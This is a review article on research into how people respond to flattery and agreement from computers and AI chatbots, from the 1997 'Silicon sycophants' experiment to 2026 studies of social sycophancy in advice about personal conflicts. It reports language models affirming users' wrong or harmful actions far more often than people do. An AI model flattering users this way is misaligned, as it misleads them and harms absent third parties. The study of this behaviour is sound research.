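# How people respond to flattery and agreement from AI assistants

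## Flattery and agreement, and how responses to them are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often praise their users and agree with what they write. This is usually called sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts or the situation warrant. Research on users' responses examines whether people who receive praise or agreement like the assistant more, trust it more, feel surer of themselves or act differently afterwards. In 1997 experimenters found that people liked a computer more when it praised them, even though they knew the praise had nothing to do with their work. Since 2024 researchers have run related experiments with chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from very large amounts of text.

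### Praise, agreement, validation, affirmation

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to leave her job in March and open a bakery. She is nervous, but she thinks her savings will carry the business for a year. The chatbot could reply that she is braver than most founders, or that the plan is sound and her savings will last the year. It could also reply that, by her own figures, the money will run out in August, and that she should find a wholesale customer before she gives notice.

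The reply about her courage praises the user, while the reply about the savings agrees with a claim that someone could check with a spreadsheet. Praise and agreement often occur together, but a chatbot could praise her courage and still criticize her budget. The same conversation could also include a remark that anyone would be nervous in her place, which validates a feeling, or a remark that she is right to keep the plan from her husband for now, which affirms an action. The remark about her husband also concerns someone who isn't there to give his side.

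Flattery is praise given whether or not the person deserves it. Sycophancy is broader and also includes unwarranted agreement and validation. Social sycophancy affirms a user's actions, perspective or self-image, rather than agreeing with a factual claim. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, similarly distinguish informational, cognitive and affective sycophancy, according to whether the system goes along with the user's factual claims, evaluations or feelings.

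All of these definitions depend on what the situation warrants, so a researcher can't classify a reply by its wording alone. "The savings will last the year" is correct if the sums work and sycophantic if they don't, and a researcher can check the sums. The question about the husband has no answer that can be checked this way, so the researcher needs an outside standard, such as what other people would think of her silence.

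Flattery ordinarily involves a self-interested motive, which a machine lacks. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) follows earlier psychologists in defining flattery as paying compliments, accurate or not, in order to be liked and to gain something. Du and colleagues point out that a language model has no such self-interest, and trace its agreeableness to training and design. Users may still suspect a motive, perhaps the company's, but it is less obvious whom to suspect than when the flatterer is a colleague who wants a promotion.

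### Flattery between people

Psychologists study flattery as a form of ingratiation, which covers the things people do to make themselves liked, such as paying compliments, agreeing with the other person's opinions and doing favors. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) is a meta-analysis of the existing experiments and field studies on ingratiation between people. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the ingratiator.

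The only source for effect sizes by tactic is second-hand, a forum post titled *Political Skills which Increase Income* that summarizes Gordon's tables. It gives d = 0.31 for flattery and d = 0.23 for agreement with the target's opinions, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 places the average person in the flattery group above about 62% of the comparison group, which is a real effect but not a large one. The post adds that the tactics did worse when the target saw through them, and that the average effect in field studies was negative. A reply to the post attributes the field result to how obvious the ingratiation was, and says the difference between laboratory and field studies is no longer significant after controlling for this. If that reading of the tables is right, the laboratory figures are for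 flattery that people mostly failed to spot.

Responses to flattery also depend on whether a person receives it or watches someone else receive it. Rogers and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say recipients tend to accept flattery because it is pleasant, fits the good opinion most people already have of themselves, and creates a feeling of debt. Recipients therefore have little reason to examine the motive. Onlookers don't experience these effects and are quicker to see a tactic. Chan and Sengupta, in *Observing flattery*, add that people who watch someone else receive a compliment spontaneously compare themselves with that person, even when the compliment seems sincere.

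The gap between recipients and onlookers does not always appear, though. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, asked 63 Italian university students to read a speech by an invented candidate in a student election. The candidate praised students in the reader's own department in one version, philosophy students in another, and nobody in the control version. None of the readers studied philosophy. Readers whose own department was praised rated him highest, those who read the praise of philosophy students rated him slightly lower, and the control group rated him lowest, but only the difference between the first group and the control group was statistically significant. The researchers then ran a larger experiment with an audience of either students or farmers, and concluded from both experiments that flattery helps the speaker with both the flattered group and observers. Suspicion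 of the speaker's motives did not explain the results. Flattery in a campaign speech is a mild case, since people expect politicians to compliment their audience.

Du and colleagues note that sycophantic chatbot replies mostly reach one user in private, without onlookers such as the colleagues who might roll their eyes at the same remark in a meeting. In experiments, participants who talk to a chatbot about their own lives are in the recipient's position, while those who read a transcript of someone else's conversation are closer to onlookers and may well judge the chatbot less favorably than the person it was talking to.

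### Two theories of why praise works

The first theory, self-enhancement, holds that people welcome praise because they want to think well of themselves. The second, one of a family of theories about cognitive consistency, holds that people want feedback that fits what they already believe about themselves, because a stable self-view makes the world predictable. Its best-known version is self-verification theory, associated with the psychologist William Swann. The two theories make the same prediction for someone with a high opinion of herself, because praise both pleases her and matches her self-view. They differ for people with a low opinion of themselves. If a man thinks he writes badly, self-enhancement theory predicts that he will prefer to hear that he writes well, while self-verification theory predicts that he will prefer to hear his own view confirmed.

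Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, gathered studies that could tell the theories apart because they measured people's self-views and varied whether the feedback was positive or negative. They counted a general preference for positive feedback, whatever the person's self-view, as self-enhancement, and a preference for feedback that matched the person's self-view as self-verification. They reported both effects as correlations (r), where 0 means no effect and, by a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

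| Response to feedback | Self-enhancement (r) | Self-verification (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings, all measures (25 studies) | .29 | .13 |
| – general mood and emotion | .31 | .05 |
| – attraction to the evaluator | .34 | .35 |
| Thoughts, all measures (38 studies) | .18 | .30 |
| – judged accuracy of the feedback | .31 | .33 |
| – attribution of success and failure | .14 | .27 |
| Choice of feedback or evaluator (19 studies) | .22 | .25 |

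The overall rows of the table support the usual summary, that feelings follow self-enhancement and thoughts follow self-verification. Praise improves nearly everyone's mood, while what people think of the praise depends more on whether it matches how they see themselves. The finer rows fit this summary less well. The two motives are about equally strong for attraction to the evaluator, which is the closest measure in the table to liking an assistant, and for judged accuracy. These are the two responses that matter most for chatbots. So a user with a low opinion of her writing may enjoy a compliment on her essay, half believe it, and not warm to the chatbot as much as a confident user would.

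Swann's theory has an exception that makes it harder to apply to chatbots. Kwang and Swann argue that people stop seeking confirmation of a negative self-view when they might lose the relationship, because someone who thinks little of them may leave. By that reasoning, people with low self-esteem should be freer to want an unflattering answer from a chatbot, which can't leave them, than from a new acquaintance. But the studies in the meta-analysis were not about chatbots, so they can't show whether this is true.

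The two theories also apply differently to agreement and praise. When a chatbot endorses the bakery plan, it confirms something the user already believes and makes her look sensible, so it satisfies both motives. Praise of her character satisfies both only if she already thinks well of herself. If the theories apply to chatbots, a wider range of people should welcome agreement than compliments.

### What experimenters measure

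Most chatbot studies use rating scales as their first measure. After the conversation, participants rate how much they liked the assistant, how good its answers were, or how willing they would be to use it again, for example from 1 to 7. These ratings are inexpensive to collect and easy to compare, and they record what participants are able and willing to report.

Measuring trust takes more care because the word covers two different beliefs. A two-factor trust scale separates performance trust, the belief that a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it has integrity. The bakery owner could come away convinced that the chatbot is good at budgets but would tell anyone what they want to hear. A single question about trust would mix these two beliefs together.

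Other measures concern the user. In studies of personal conflicts, participants rate how far they were in the right (self-rated rightness) and how willing they are to apologize, put things right or change their behavior (repair intention). As one rises, the other should usually fall, but many people apologize to keep the peace even when they are sure they did nothing wrong. Repair intention also covers only what participants say they are willing to do, so a high rating doesn't show that they went on to apologize.

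Studies of opinions measure attitude extremity and certainty. Extremity is the distance between a person's answer and the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a participant who moves from 60 to 75 in favor of a policy goes from an extremity of 10 to 25, as does an opponent who moves from 40 to 25. If a chatbot agrees with both participants and they move this way, their average opinion stays at 50, and a researcher who looks only at averages will miss the change. Certainty is how sure people are of their answer. Someone can stay at 60 and become far more certain, which makes the opinion harder to shift later.

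Task scores depend least on self-report. Participants solve a problem or make a decision with a chatbot's help, and the experimenter counts right answers. This measure only works for tasks that have right answers, so it suits the bakery's cash flow but not the silence toward the husband.

There is no reason to expect these measures to agree. In Gordon's results, liking rose more than judgments of performance did, and in Kwang and Swann's, mood rose more than belief. A user may enjoy praise but discount it. She may also distrust a chatbot in general and still leave the conversation surer of her plan, because its agreement supported what she wanted to believe and she never asked herself how much weight it deserved. People can even doubt a compliment on reflection while their automatic reaction to it is warmer. *Consistency over flattery* argues that the meta-analysis may be premature in concluding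 that feelings follow self-enhancement, since the research behind it relied on feelings that people consciously reported. The paper examines implicit and behavioral responses instead and finds self-verification in them. In chatbot studies, a high liking score is therefore weak evidence that flattery or agreement influenced the user, and a low trust score is weak evidence that it did not.

### The comparison condition

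Experiments on sycophancy measure the difference between a group given an agreeable chatbot and a comparison group. Depending on the experiment, the comparison group may get a critical chatbot that challenges the user, a neutral one that gives information without taking sides, or a default model with no instructions to be more or less agreeable.

The measured effect of an agreeable chatbot depends heavily on which chatbot it is compared with. In an invented example, participants rate how right they were in a quarrel on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average is 5.4 after an agreeable chatbot, 5.2 after the default one, 4.4 after a neutral one and 3.5 after a critical one. A team that compares the agreeable chatbot with the critical one reports a large difference of 1.9 points, but nearly half of it comes from criticism lowering the ratings, which a reader can't tell from the 1.9 alone. A team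 that compares the same agreeable chatbot with the neutral one reports a difference of 1.0. A team that compares it with the default reports 0.2 and may conclude that sycophancy hardly matters, but the difference is small because the default model was already agreeable and the instruction to agree added little.

Even a neutral baseline is hard to build. A user who describes a painful quarrel and gets back an even-handed list of considerations may well take the restraint for disapproval. Critical replies raise another problem, since good criticism usually contains information. A bakery owner who learns from a critical reply that her money runs out in August may change her plan because of the date, whatever the tone. To isolate the effect of agreement, an experimenter would have to give every group the same facts and vary only the stance. Measuring participants' views before the conversation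 as well as after it would show which group's views changed.

The default condition shows what happens to people who use the product as it comes, which is the most practical question. But companies retrain their models and change the hidden instructions that shape tone, so two teams that compare an agreeable chatbot with "the default" a year apart may be using quite different baselines.

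## The 1997 experiment on flattering computers and its successors

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) opens with preschool children looking at a bag of popcorn on a television screen. An adult asks what will happen to the popcorn if someone turns the set upside down, and many of the children say it will spill out. Reeves and Nass argue that adults, including experienced users, also respond to media as they would to real people and places. The research program built on this idea, called computers as social actors (CASA), holds that people apply the social rules of human interaction to computers.

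*The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) describes the method used in CASA experiments. A researcher takes a finding from social psychology, such as that people like those who flatter them, reruns the experiment with a computer in one of the human roles, and checks whether the finding still holds.

### The animal-guessing game

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested how people respond to flattery from a computer. They had 41 people play a cooperative guessing game with a computer. Miura and Nittono, who later reran the game in Japan, describe it in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The participant thought of an animal and answered yes-or-no questions about it, and the computer then named an animal. If the guess was right, the participant thought of another animal. If it was wrong, the participant typed in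 a new question to help the program guess better in future. When the computer gave praise, it was for these questions.

One group received positive messages that they believed were based on an evaluation of the questions. Fogg and Nass call this sincere praise. The flattery group also received positive messages but knew that the feedback was noncontingent, meaning that it did not depend on how well they did. A third group received generic feedback. Miura and Nittono describe this group as seeing no message at all. If so, the flattered participants received more feedback than the third group, as well as kinder feedback.

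The comparison between flattery and sincere praise is clever because the two groups differed mainly in what they believed about the messages. In the later popular book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass and Yen describe the sincere praise as only seemingly sincere and add that the flattery group knew the program could not evaluate anything. Any gap between the groups would therefore show how much believing the praise matters.

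Fogg and Nass found that, compared with participants who received generic feedback, flattered participants reported a better mood, rated their own performance higher, evaluated the interaction more positively and thought better of the computer. Participants who received sincere praise responded in much the same way as those who were flattered.

All four outcomes are self-reports, including performance. On the questionnaire items that Miura and Nittono reused from the 1997 study, participants rated, for example, how capable they felt, how satisfied they were with their own performance, and how insightful or helpful the computer was. The higher performance ratings therefore mean that flattered people thought they had done better after compliments they knew were unrelated to their performance, not that they wrote better questions.

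Nass and Yen say this happens because people happily accept praise, and they advise readers to give praise even when unsure it is accurate. A simpler explanation is that people in a good mood rate everything more highly, including themselves and the computer. If so, the four outcomes are more like repeated measurements of one effect than separate findings.

Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person. Their experiment had no human flatterer, so they compared their results with those in the psychology literature. Johnson and Gardner point out that this kind of comparison can't establish how similar the two reactions are, because the participants, the task and the measures all differ. To find out, an experimenter would have to give all participants the same messages through the same screen and tell half the participants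 that a person was writing. Most of the CASA studies that did this, on matters other than flattery, found that people reacted to computers in the same way as to people, but more weakly.

### What 41 participants can show

Forty-one people in three groups makes about 14 per group, which is very few for a study of this kind. The usual way to judge a sample is by its power, the chance that the experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two groups of n people each, the smallest true difference that gives 80% power is roughly

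d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n),

where d is measured in standard deviations, 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed to clear that cut-off four times out of five. With n = 14 this comes to 1.06, and a correction for small samples raises it to about 1.1.

That effect is very large by the standards of this field. The second-hand summary of Gordon's meta-analysis gave d = 0.31 for flattery between people. If computer flattery had an effect of that size, an experiment with 14 people per group would detect it only about one time in eight, and reaching 80% power would take around 165 people per group.

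Yet Fogg and Nass reported differences on all four outcomes. With groups this small, an observed difference must be nearly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Either flattery from a computer worked far better in this laboratory than flattery between people usually does, or chance made the observed differences larger than the true ones. Chance routinely has this effect in small experiments, because only unusually large differences reach significance. The direction of the result is believable because it fits Kwang and Swann's findings on mood, but the true effect is probably smaller than reported.

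The evidence comparing flattery with sincere praise is weaker, because it rests on finding little difference between them. Even if the two groups' averages had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would run from about −0.78 to +0.78 standard deviations. Believing the praise could have added more than twice the entire effect of flattery between people, and this experiment might well have missed it. Showing that sincere praise and flattery are equivalent to within 0.3 standard deviations would take about 190 people in each group.

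The 1997 study offers some evidence that praise works when people know it is empty, but very little evidence that it works as well as praise they believe. People have mostly repeated the stronger claim. A blog at The Chronicle of Higher Education, for instance, stated as fact that users liked the program as much when its praise was meaningless as when it was accurate.

### Playing the game again

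Johnson, Gardner and Wiles repeated the guessing game in 2004 and compared participants who had more and less experience with computers. According to Johnson and Gardner, the experienced participants were in a better mood after flattery, judged the computer's performance more favorably and tended to believe that it was telling the truth. The inexperienced participants did not show this pattern. An informal survey by the same team confirmed that most people expect the opposite, since experienced users should know that computers are only machines. Miura and Nittono report that flattery did not make the experienced participants like the computer more, so the replication was partial even for them.

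The role of experience is not well supported. Johnson and Gardner (2005) followed it up in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, a study of teamwork with 60 students, and found no significant effects in the group as a whole. They then divided the group into 32 less experienced and 28 more experienced users, as the flattery study had led them to expect they should, and found effects only among the more experienced users. But each half was spread over three conditions, with roughly ten people in each. Finding a significant result in only one half also doesn't show that the halves differ, because that requires a direct test of the difference. Two years later, Johnson and Gardner themselves wrote that very little evidence for a link with experience had been reported.

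In 2011 Miura and Nittono published two experiments with Japanese students, the second of which used the guessing game. They recruited 60 people for it and analyzed 50 after excluding outliers. They told all participants that the program was an artificial intelligence still in training, that it would often guess wrong, and that its feedback was random. The program guessed correctly in only about one round in 24. A flattering version mostly displayed messages such as "this question is good", a critical version mostly displayed messages saying that participants weren't very good at writing questions, and a third version displayed no feedback.

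| Average rating | Flattering | No messages | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the computer (1–7) | 4.61 | 4.58 | 3.69 |
| Calmness (3–12) | 8.59 | 7.25 | 7.31 |
| Positive mood (3–12) | 6.82 | 5.95 | 6.31 |
| Own performance (1–10) | 4.51 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Computer's performance (1–10) | 3.43 | 4.31 | 3.82 |

Only the first two rows contain statistically significant differences. Participants liked the critical computer less than the other two, and felt calmer after the flattering one. They liked the flattering and silent computers about equally, with a difference of 0.03 on a 7-point scale. Flattery also did not raise self-esteem, which Miura and Nittono measured separately.

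These groups averaged 17 people, so the objection to the 1997 study applies here too. The gap in positive mood is about half a standard deviation, larger than the figure for flattery between people, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The result for liking is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction, though the table makes a very large effect doubtful. Without the silent version, flattery would have appeared to make people like the computer more.

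Miura and Nittono also asked participants how much the feedback had reflected their performance. Everyone had been told that it was random, so the correct answer was 1 on a 10-point scale, meaning "not at all". The average was 4.92. Perhaps people don't fully take in a statement that feedback is meaningless once they start receiving compliments. But the group that had seen no messages averaged 4.60, which suggests that many people picked a number near the middle. Either way, participants may not believe it when they are told that praise is meaningless, and the interpretation of the 1997 experiment depends on their believing it.

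### Liking a computer and following its advice

The other experiments of the period used trivia questions instead of animal guessing. Because trivia questions have right answers, the researchers could measure what people learned from the computer, or whether they followed its suggestions.

Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise?*, had 134 people read 30 trivia facts on a computer and then answer multiple-choice questions about them. In the praise condition, the program complimented participants on their answers ("Wow! You are doing a fine job!") and politely asked them to try again after mistakes. In the criticism condition, it responded to mistakes with remarks such as "No, what is wrong with you" and to right answers with a bare "OK". All participants read these comments, and half also heard them through headphones. The experiment had no neutral condition, and the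 feedback depended on the answers, so it compared praise with criticism and did not test flattery that people knew to be empty.

Bracken and colleagues' results only partly support their abstract, which reports higher motivation, perceived ability and recall among participants who received text-only criticism. The study has a reputation for showing that criticism in text helps people learn, but participants who received criticism recalled 10.10 facts on average and those who received praise 9.32, a difference well within what chance would produce. Participants who only read the comments recalled more facts (10.83) than those who also heard them (7.96), whether the comments were praise or criticism. Perceived ability was also higher with text alone, but did not differ reliably between praise and criticism.

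Motivation ratings showed the advertised pattern only faintly. They averaged 2.86 on a 9-point scale after written criticism and 2.60 after written praise, and the result was on the border of statistical significance. The lowest average, 2.16, came from people who heard the criticism spoken. It would be equally fair to say that spoken criticism discouraged people or that written criticism motivated them.

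Participants did rate the praising computer as nicer, by 2.99 to 2.61. This difference, about 0.29 standard deviations, is much smaller than any the 1997 study could have detected. Both averages are low. On this scale, 1 meant total disagreement with statements describing the computer as, for example, warm or kind, so even participants who were praised mostly disagreed.

Praise also seems to make a computer look less intelligent. Among participants who only read the comments, the critical computer scored 2.98 for intelligence and the praising one 2.18. Bracken and colleagues relate this to an older experiment in which readers judged a negative book reviewer more intelligent but less kind than a positive one. The flattering computer in the Japanese guessing game also got the lowest marks for performance, though not by a reliable margin. Both results are hard to reconcile with the 1997 finding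 that flattery improved people's general opinion of the computer. Users may well like a program that praises them and still think it less intelligent.

In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, Lee (2008) tested whether people follow a flattering computer's suggestions. Participants played a trivia game with a computer that they knew could be wrong. It gave some participants only factual feedback and gave others the same kind of feedback plus praise for their performance. Lee also varied whether the computer communicated through text with a cartoon character or through synthetic speech, and whether it appeared male or female.

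As in 1997, flattery improved people's impression of the computer and their evaluation of its performance, but only with the text and cartoon character, and only among women. It also made participants more suspicious about whether the computer's feedback was correct, and they followed its suggestions less often. In terms of the two-factor trust scale, they had probably begun to doubt the computer's honesty, although Lee measured whether they doubted its feedback, not its character.

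Miura and Nittono based the first of their two experiments on Lee's, but left out the characters and voices. They gave 72 students 25 trivia questions with two possible answers each. On 18 questions, the computer said whether the student's answer was right and added a flattering remark, a critical remark or nothing. On the remaining seven, it suggested that the answer the student had not chosen was correct and let the student choose again. Students changed their answer an average of 1.21 times with the flattering computer, 1.33 times with the critical one and 2.08 times with the one that made no remarks. The differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the same direction as Lee's result.

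Flattery did not make students like the computer more in this experiment either. The flattering computer and the one without remarks both scored 4.03 out of 7 for friendliness, and students thought the flattering one was less responsible and sensible. Some wrote that the feedback was hard to believe or had made them angry. Miura and Nittono suspect that students took the compliments for sarcasm, which is plausible because the computer knew all the answers and kept praising them for getting one right. Miura and Nittono simplified the messages for the guessing game, where people found the flattering computer as friendly as the silent one.

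These trivia experiments provide no evidence that flattery made people follow a computer's advice, at least when users could easily tell the compliments apart from the information they had to judge.

### Habit or belief

To explain these findings, CASA researchers proposed that people respond socially to computers out of automatic habit, triggered by cues and not by beliefs. They called this mindlessness. Johnson and Gardner list three cues, which are that computers use words, respond to what the user did before, and fill roles that people used to fill. On this account, a compliment in plain language triggers the usual reaction to compliments before the user has considered where it came from. Chiasson (2004), a thesis that tested CASA effects on adults and children, adds that people can briefly suppress such reactions if they stop to think, but can't keep checking every one.

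The main rival explanation is the anthropomorphism account, in which people respond socially to a computer because they attribute human qualities to it. On this account, a user's response to flattery depends on what she believes about the computer. Its compliments should please her if she thinks it can judge her work, and they should mostly lose their effect if she has been told it can't judge anything.

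The two accounts disagree about several things that the flattery experiments varied.

| | Mindlessness account | Anthropomorphism account |
|---|---|---|
| Users know the praise is empty | Little difference | Praise should lose much of its effect |
| Users have a lot of experience | Stronger effect, as habits are more ingrained | Weaker effect, as they know what the machine is |
| The interface is more humanlike | Simple cues should be enough | Stronger effect |

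Fogg and Nass's result favors the mindlessness account on the first row, because praise worked even though people knew it was empty. This support is limited, as the study could not rule out that empty praise worked much less well than believed praise, which the anthropomorphism account would predict. The effect may also have been hardly social at all, since self-enhancement would be enough to explain it. Someone who reads in a fortune cookie that she has rare talents may smile and think well of the restaurant without treating the cookie as a person, even mindlessly.

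The 2004 replication also favors mindlessness on the second row, and Johnson and Gardner rely on it. They argue that practice makes a task automatic, so people who use computers all the time pay less attention and respond more from habit. But their experienced participants also tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth, and that belief could explain the results by itself. People who have used computers for years may have learned that what computers report is usually accurate, and so give more weight to a compliment from one.

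Lee's results are difficult for both accounts on the third row. A cartoon character and a voice both make a computer more humanlike, yet flattery worked with the character and not with the voice. Lee suggests that synthetic speech suppresses social responses. Bracken and colleagues suspected that their spoken comments sounded stilted, and noted a short delay before each one. An artificial voice may remind people that they are dealing with a machine. This would fit an anthropomorphism account in which the quality of the humanlike features matters, but the explanation was proposed after the results were known.

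The suspicion Lee found is the clearest evidence against mindlessness as a complete explanation, because people responding automatically would not question whether a flattering computer's verdicts were sound. The students who found the compliments sarcastic or infuriating weren't responding automatically either. But Lee's flattered participants liked the computer more even though they believed it less. They quite possibly had a quick, warm reaction to the praise and a slower, skeptical judgment of what the computer was telling them. Mindlessness would then explain the liking, and the competing account would explain the disbelief.

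The CASA researchers also argued against anthropomorphism as an explanation because most participants, when questioned afterwards, insisted that they would never respond socially to a computer. Johnson and Gardner take this to show that the participants did not think of computers as human, and add that educated, experienced users are unlikely to have that delusion. This refutes only an extreme version of the explanation, because a person can believe that a program can recognize a good question, which is one human quality, without believing that it is human.

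CASA researchers also considered whether people respond to the programmer behind the machine. Johnson and Gardner report that most participants had no programmer in mind, and that people behave differently when they think they are communicating with a programmer through the computer. Whether people have a programmer in mind matters more for flattery than for other social responses, because a compliment can make people wonder what the flatterer wants. In *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang ran five studies comparing compliments from service robots and human staff in shops. Consumers were more receptive to flattery from a robot but preferred praise from a human. They saw a human's flattery as self-interested and a human's praise as well-meant, but thought the robot had no motive.

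The shoppers reacted differently depending on who was speaking and why, which is hard to reconcile with a purely automatic response. This is also a reason to doubt that flattery from machines has the same effects as flattery from people. People may tolerate more flattery from a machine because they don't suspect it of wanting anything, and for the same reason they may give its honest praise less credit.

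### From canned compliments to chatbots

No one appears to have directly replicated the 1997 experiment using a language-model chatbot. Researchers who study chatbots often cite it, but they have generally designed new studies around conversations and opinions instead of rerunning the guessing game with its three groups.

The original design would be difficult to transfer to chatbots. In 1997 the compliments were stock phrases, and an experimenter could truthfully say that they had nothing to do with what the participant had typed. A chatbot that praises the bakery owner's plan will probably mention her savings and her opening date, which gives her some reason to doubt an experimenter who says the compliment is meaningless. But the chatbot might have given almost any plan the same compliment. Such flattery is harder to recognize than a stock phrase, so the suspicion that the trivia players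 showed may be less common.

Users have also changed since 1997. Chiasson raised the possibility that CASA results came from adults who first used computers late in life and weren't used to such smart machines. Few users today fit that description. If the 2004 finding on experience holds up, lifelong users should respond more to a machine's praise than the 1997 participants did. But they may also have learned from many conversations with chatbots that the praise comes with every answer, which the general computer use examined in the 2004 study would not have taught them.

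## How agreement changes users' judgment of their own conflicts

People tell chatbots about quarrels with partners, relatives and friends, and an assistant that takes their side may affect someone who isn't in the conversation. In the early experiments, by contrast, computers praised people for animal questions and trivia answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about such quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

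Social sycophancy can occur even when a chatbot contradicts the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it rejects the user's statement but still takes their side. Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly counted agreement with factual claims, so they would have missed this.

### How often models side with the user

The first comparison used 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with an answer from a person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, explain that nearly all the human answers were top-rated comments on Reddit forums, while 39 came from professional advice columnists. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then sorted the replies into four classes. A reply could explicitly affirm what the user had done or planned, explicitly not affirm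 it, affirm it implicitly, or be neutral or irrelevant. The main measure, the action endorsement rate, uses only the explicit replies:

endorsement rate = affirming replies ÷ (affirming + non-affirming replies).

Among replies that took a clear position, people affirmed the user 39.1% of the time. The models' rates ran from 77.2% for a small Mistral model to 94.3% for DeepSeek, with an average of about 87%. The averages differ by 48 percentage points, and the article's abstract describes the same comparison as AI affirming users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% must mean percentage points, because 49% more than 39% would be only 58%, well below every model's rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a model as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view, but the models did so more than twice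 as often as people.

But most replies did not take a clear position, and the endorsement rate excludes those replies. The counts in Cheng and colleagues' preprint can be used to calculate a rate that includes them.

| Share of all replies to the advice questions | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirms the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly does not affirm it | 19% | 3% |
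| Implicit, neutral or irrelevant | 69% | 72% |

On this count the models still affirm users about twice as often as people do, but the gap is 13 points instead of 48. The contrast is larger in the second row, where people objected in about one reply in five and the models in about one in thirty. Cheng's statement that "by default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong", quoted in Stanford (2026), describes these numbers better than the headline figure does. Two of the smaller models, from Mistral and Qwen, explicitly affirmed users about as rarely as people did but still hardly ever objected.

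The team left out the unclear replies because they were hard to label consistently. Two trained annotators checked a sample and agreed on only 49% of labels when they used all four classes, mostly because they couldn't tell implicit affirmation from neutrality. They agreed on 84% when they used only the two explicit classes. The researchers faced the same difficulty in the experiments, where they had to decide what a neutral assistant would look like.

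The second comparison used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge whether they behaved badly. The readers had decided against the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of them on average. One poster had found no bins in a park and hung bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The readers blamed him, saying visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called his intention to clean up commendable and blamed the park.

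The 51% figure is hard to interpret. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers selected posts that readers had condemned. They also made the models choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have cleared about half the posters too. To distinguish leniency from unreliability, we would also need to know how often the models condemned posters whom the community had cleared. The result does show that a user who was in the wrong by this forum's standards had about an even chance of being told otherwise. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the rate was 56%.

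For the last comparison, the researchers took 6,560 sentences from an advice forum in which people mention doing or planning something harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature or lying about when they sent documents. The average endorsement rate was 47%, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The exclusions matter even more here, because GPT-5's rate of 57% comes from the 8% of its replies that took an explicit position. It openly endorsed the harmful action in about 4% of all cases. There is no human baseline for these sentences. The team ran all the tests between March and August 2025, and the rates may not hold for models released since.

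In a July 2026 letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Peking University life scientist Shaoshuai Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions their method. Meng's main point, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that the human responses used for comparison, highly rated comments and expert answers, may not reflect how people behave in real social life, where they are "also likely to behave sycophantically". A friend who hears about the pregnancy announcement or the unwashed dishes has reasons to be kind that a stranger on Reddit doesn't have.

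In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues argue that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI system to play. Users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion, so no single human comparison is perfect. They chose people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because users often see AI as external and objective, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They leave open whether close friends would have differed from the models more or less than these groups did.

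This is a reasonable defense of one standard, since the models gave a misleadingly favorable answer if a user wants to know what an uninvolved person would think. But Meng's objection limits the broader claim that AI is more sycophantic than humans, because the comparison covers only strangers and columnists, and voters had already selected most of the strangers' comments. It doesn't affect the experiments, which compare one assistant with another.

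### Study 2a: imagined dilemmas

In study 2a, 804 people read one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined being its poster. In one, the poster tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. In another, a wealthy woman gives a cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer purse, and the girl's mother is furious at being outspent. The researchers picked disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not.

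Each participant then read a reply from an AI model, which told the poster either that he was not in the wrong (the agreeing version) or that he was (the disapproving version). Half of each group read a reply in a neutral style, and the other half read one in the style of a close friend, with openings like "Hey there". Participants wrote their impressions and a message to the other person in the dispute. Answering as the poster, they then rated how right his behavior was and how far he should make amends. Finally, they rated the AI.

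In the neutral style, people who read the agreeing reply rated the behavior 2.07 points more right on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.39). Their repair intention was 1.34 points lower (1.03 to 1.65). Cheng and colleagues express these results as a rise of about 62% and a fall of about 28%. A friendly tone did not reliably change either effect.

These effects are very large, but the task made large effects likely. The participants had no history with the sister-in-law and no reputation to defend. They read a few paragraphs about strangers, then a reply that directly answered the question on the questionnaire. In this respect they were more like onlookers than recipients, even though the instructions asked them to imagine being recipients.

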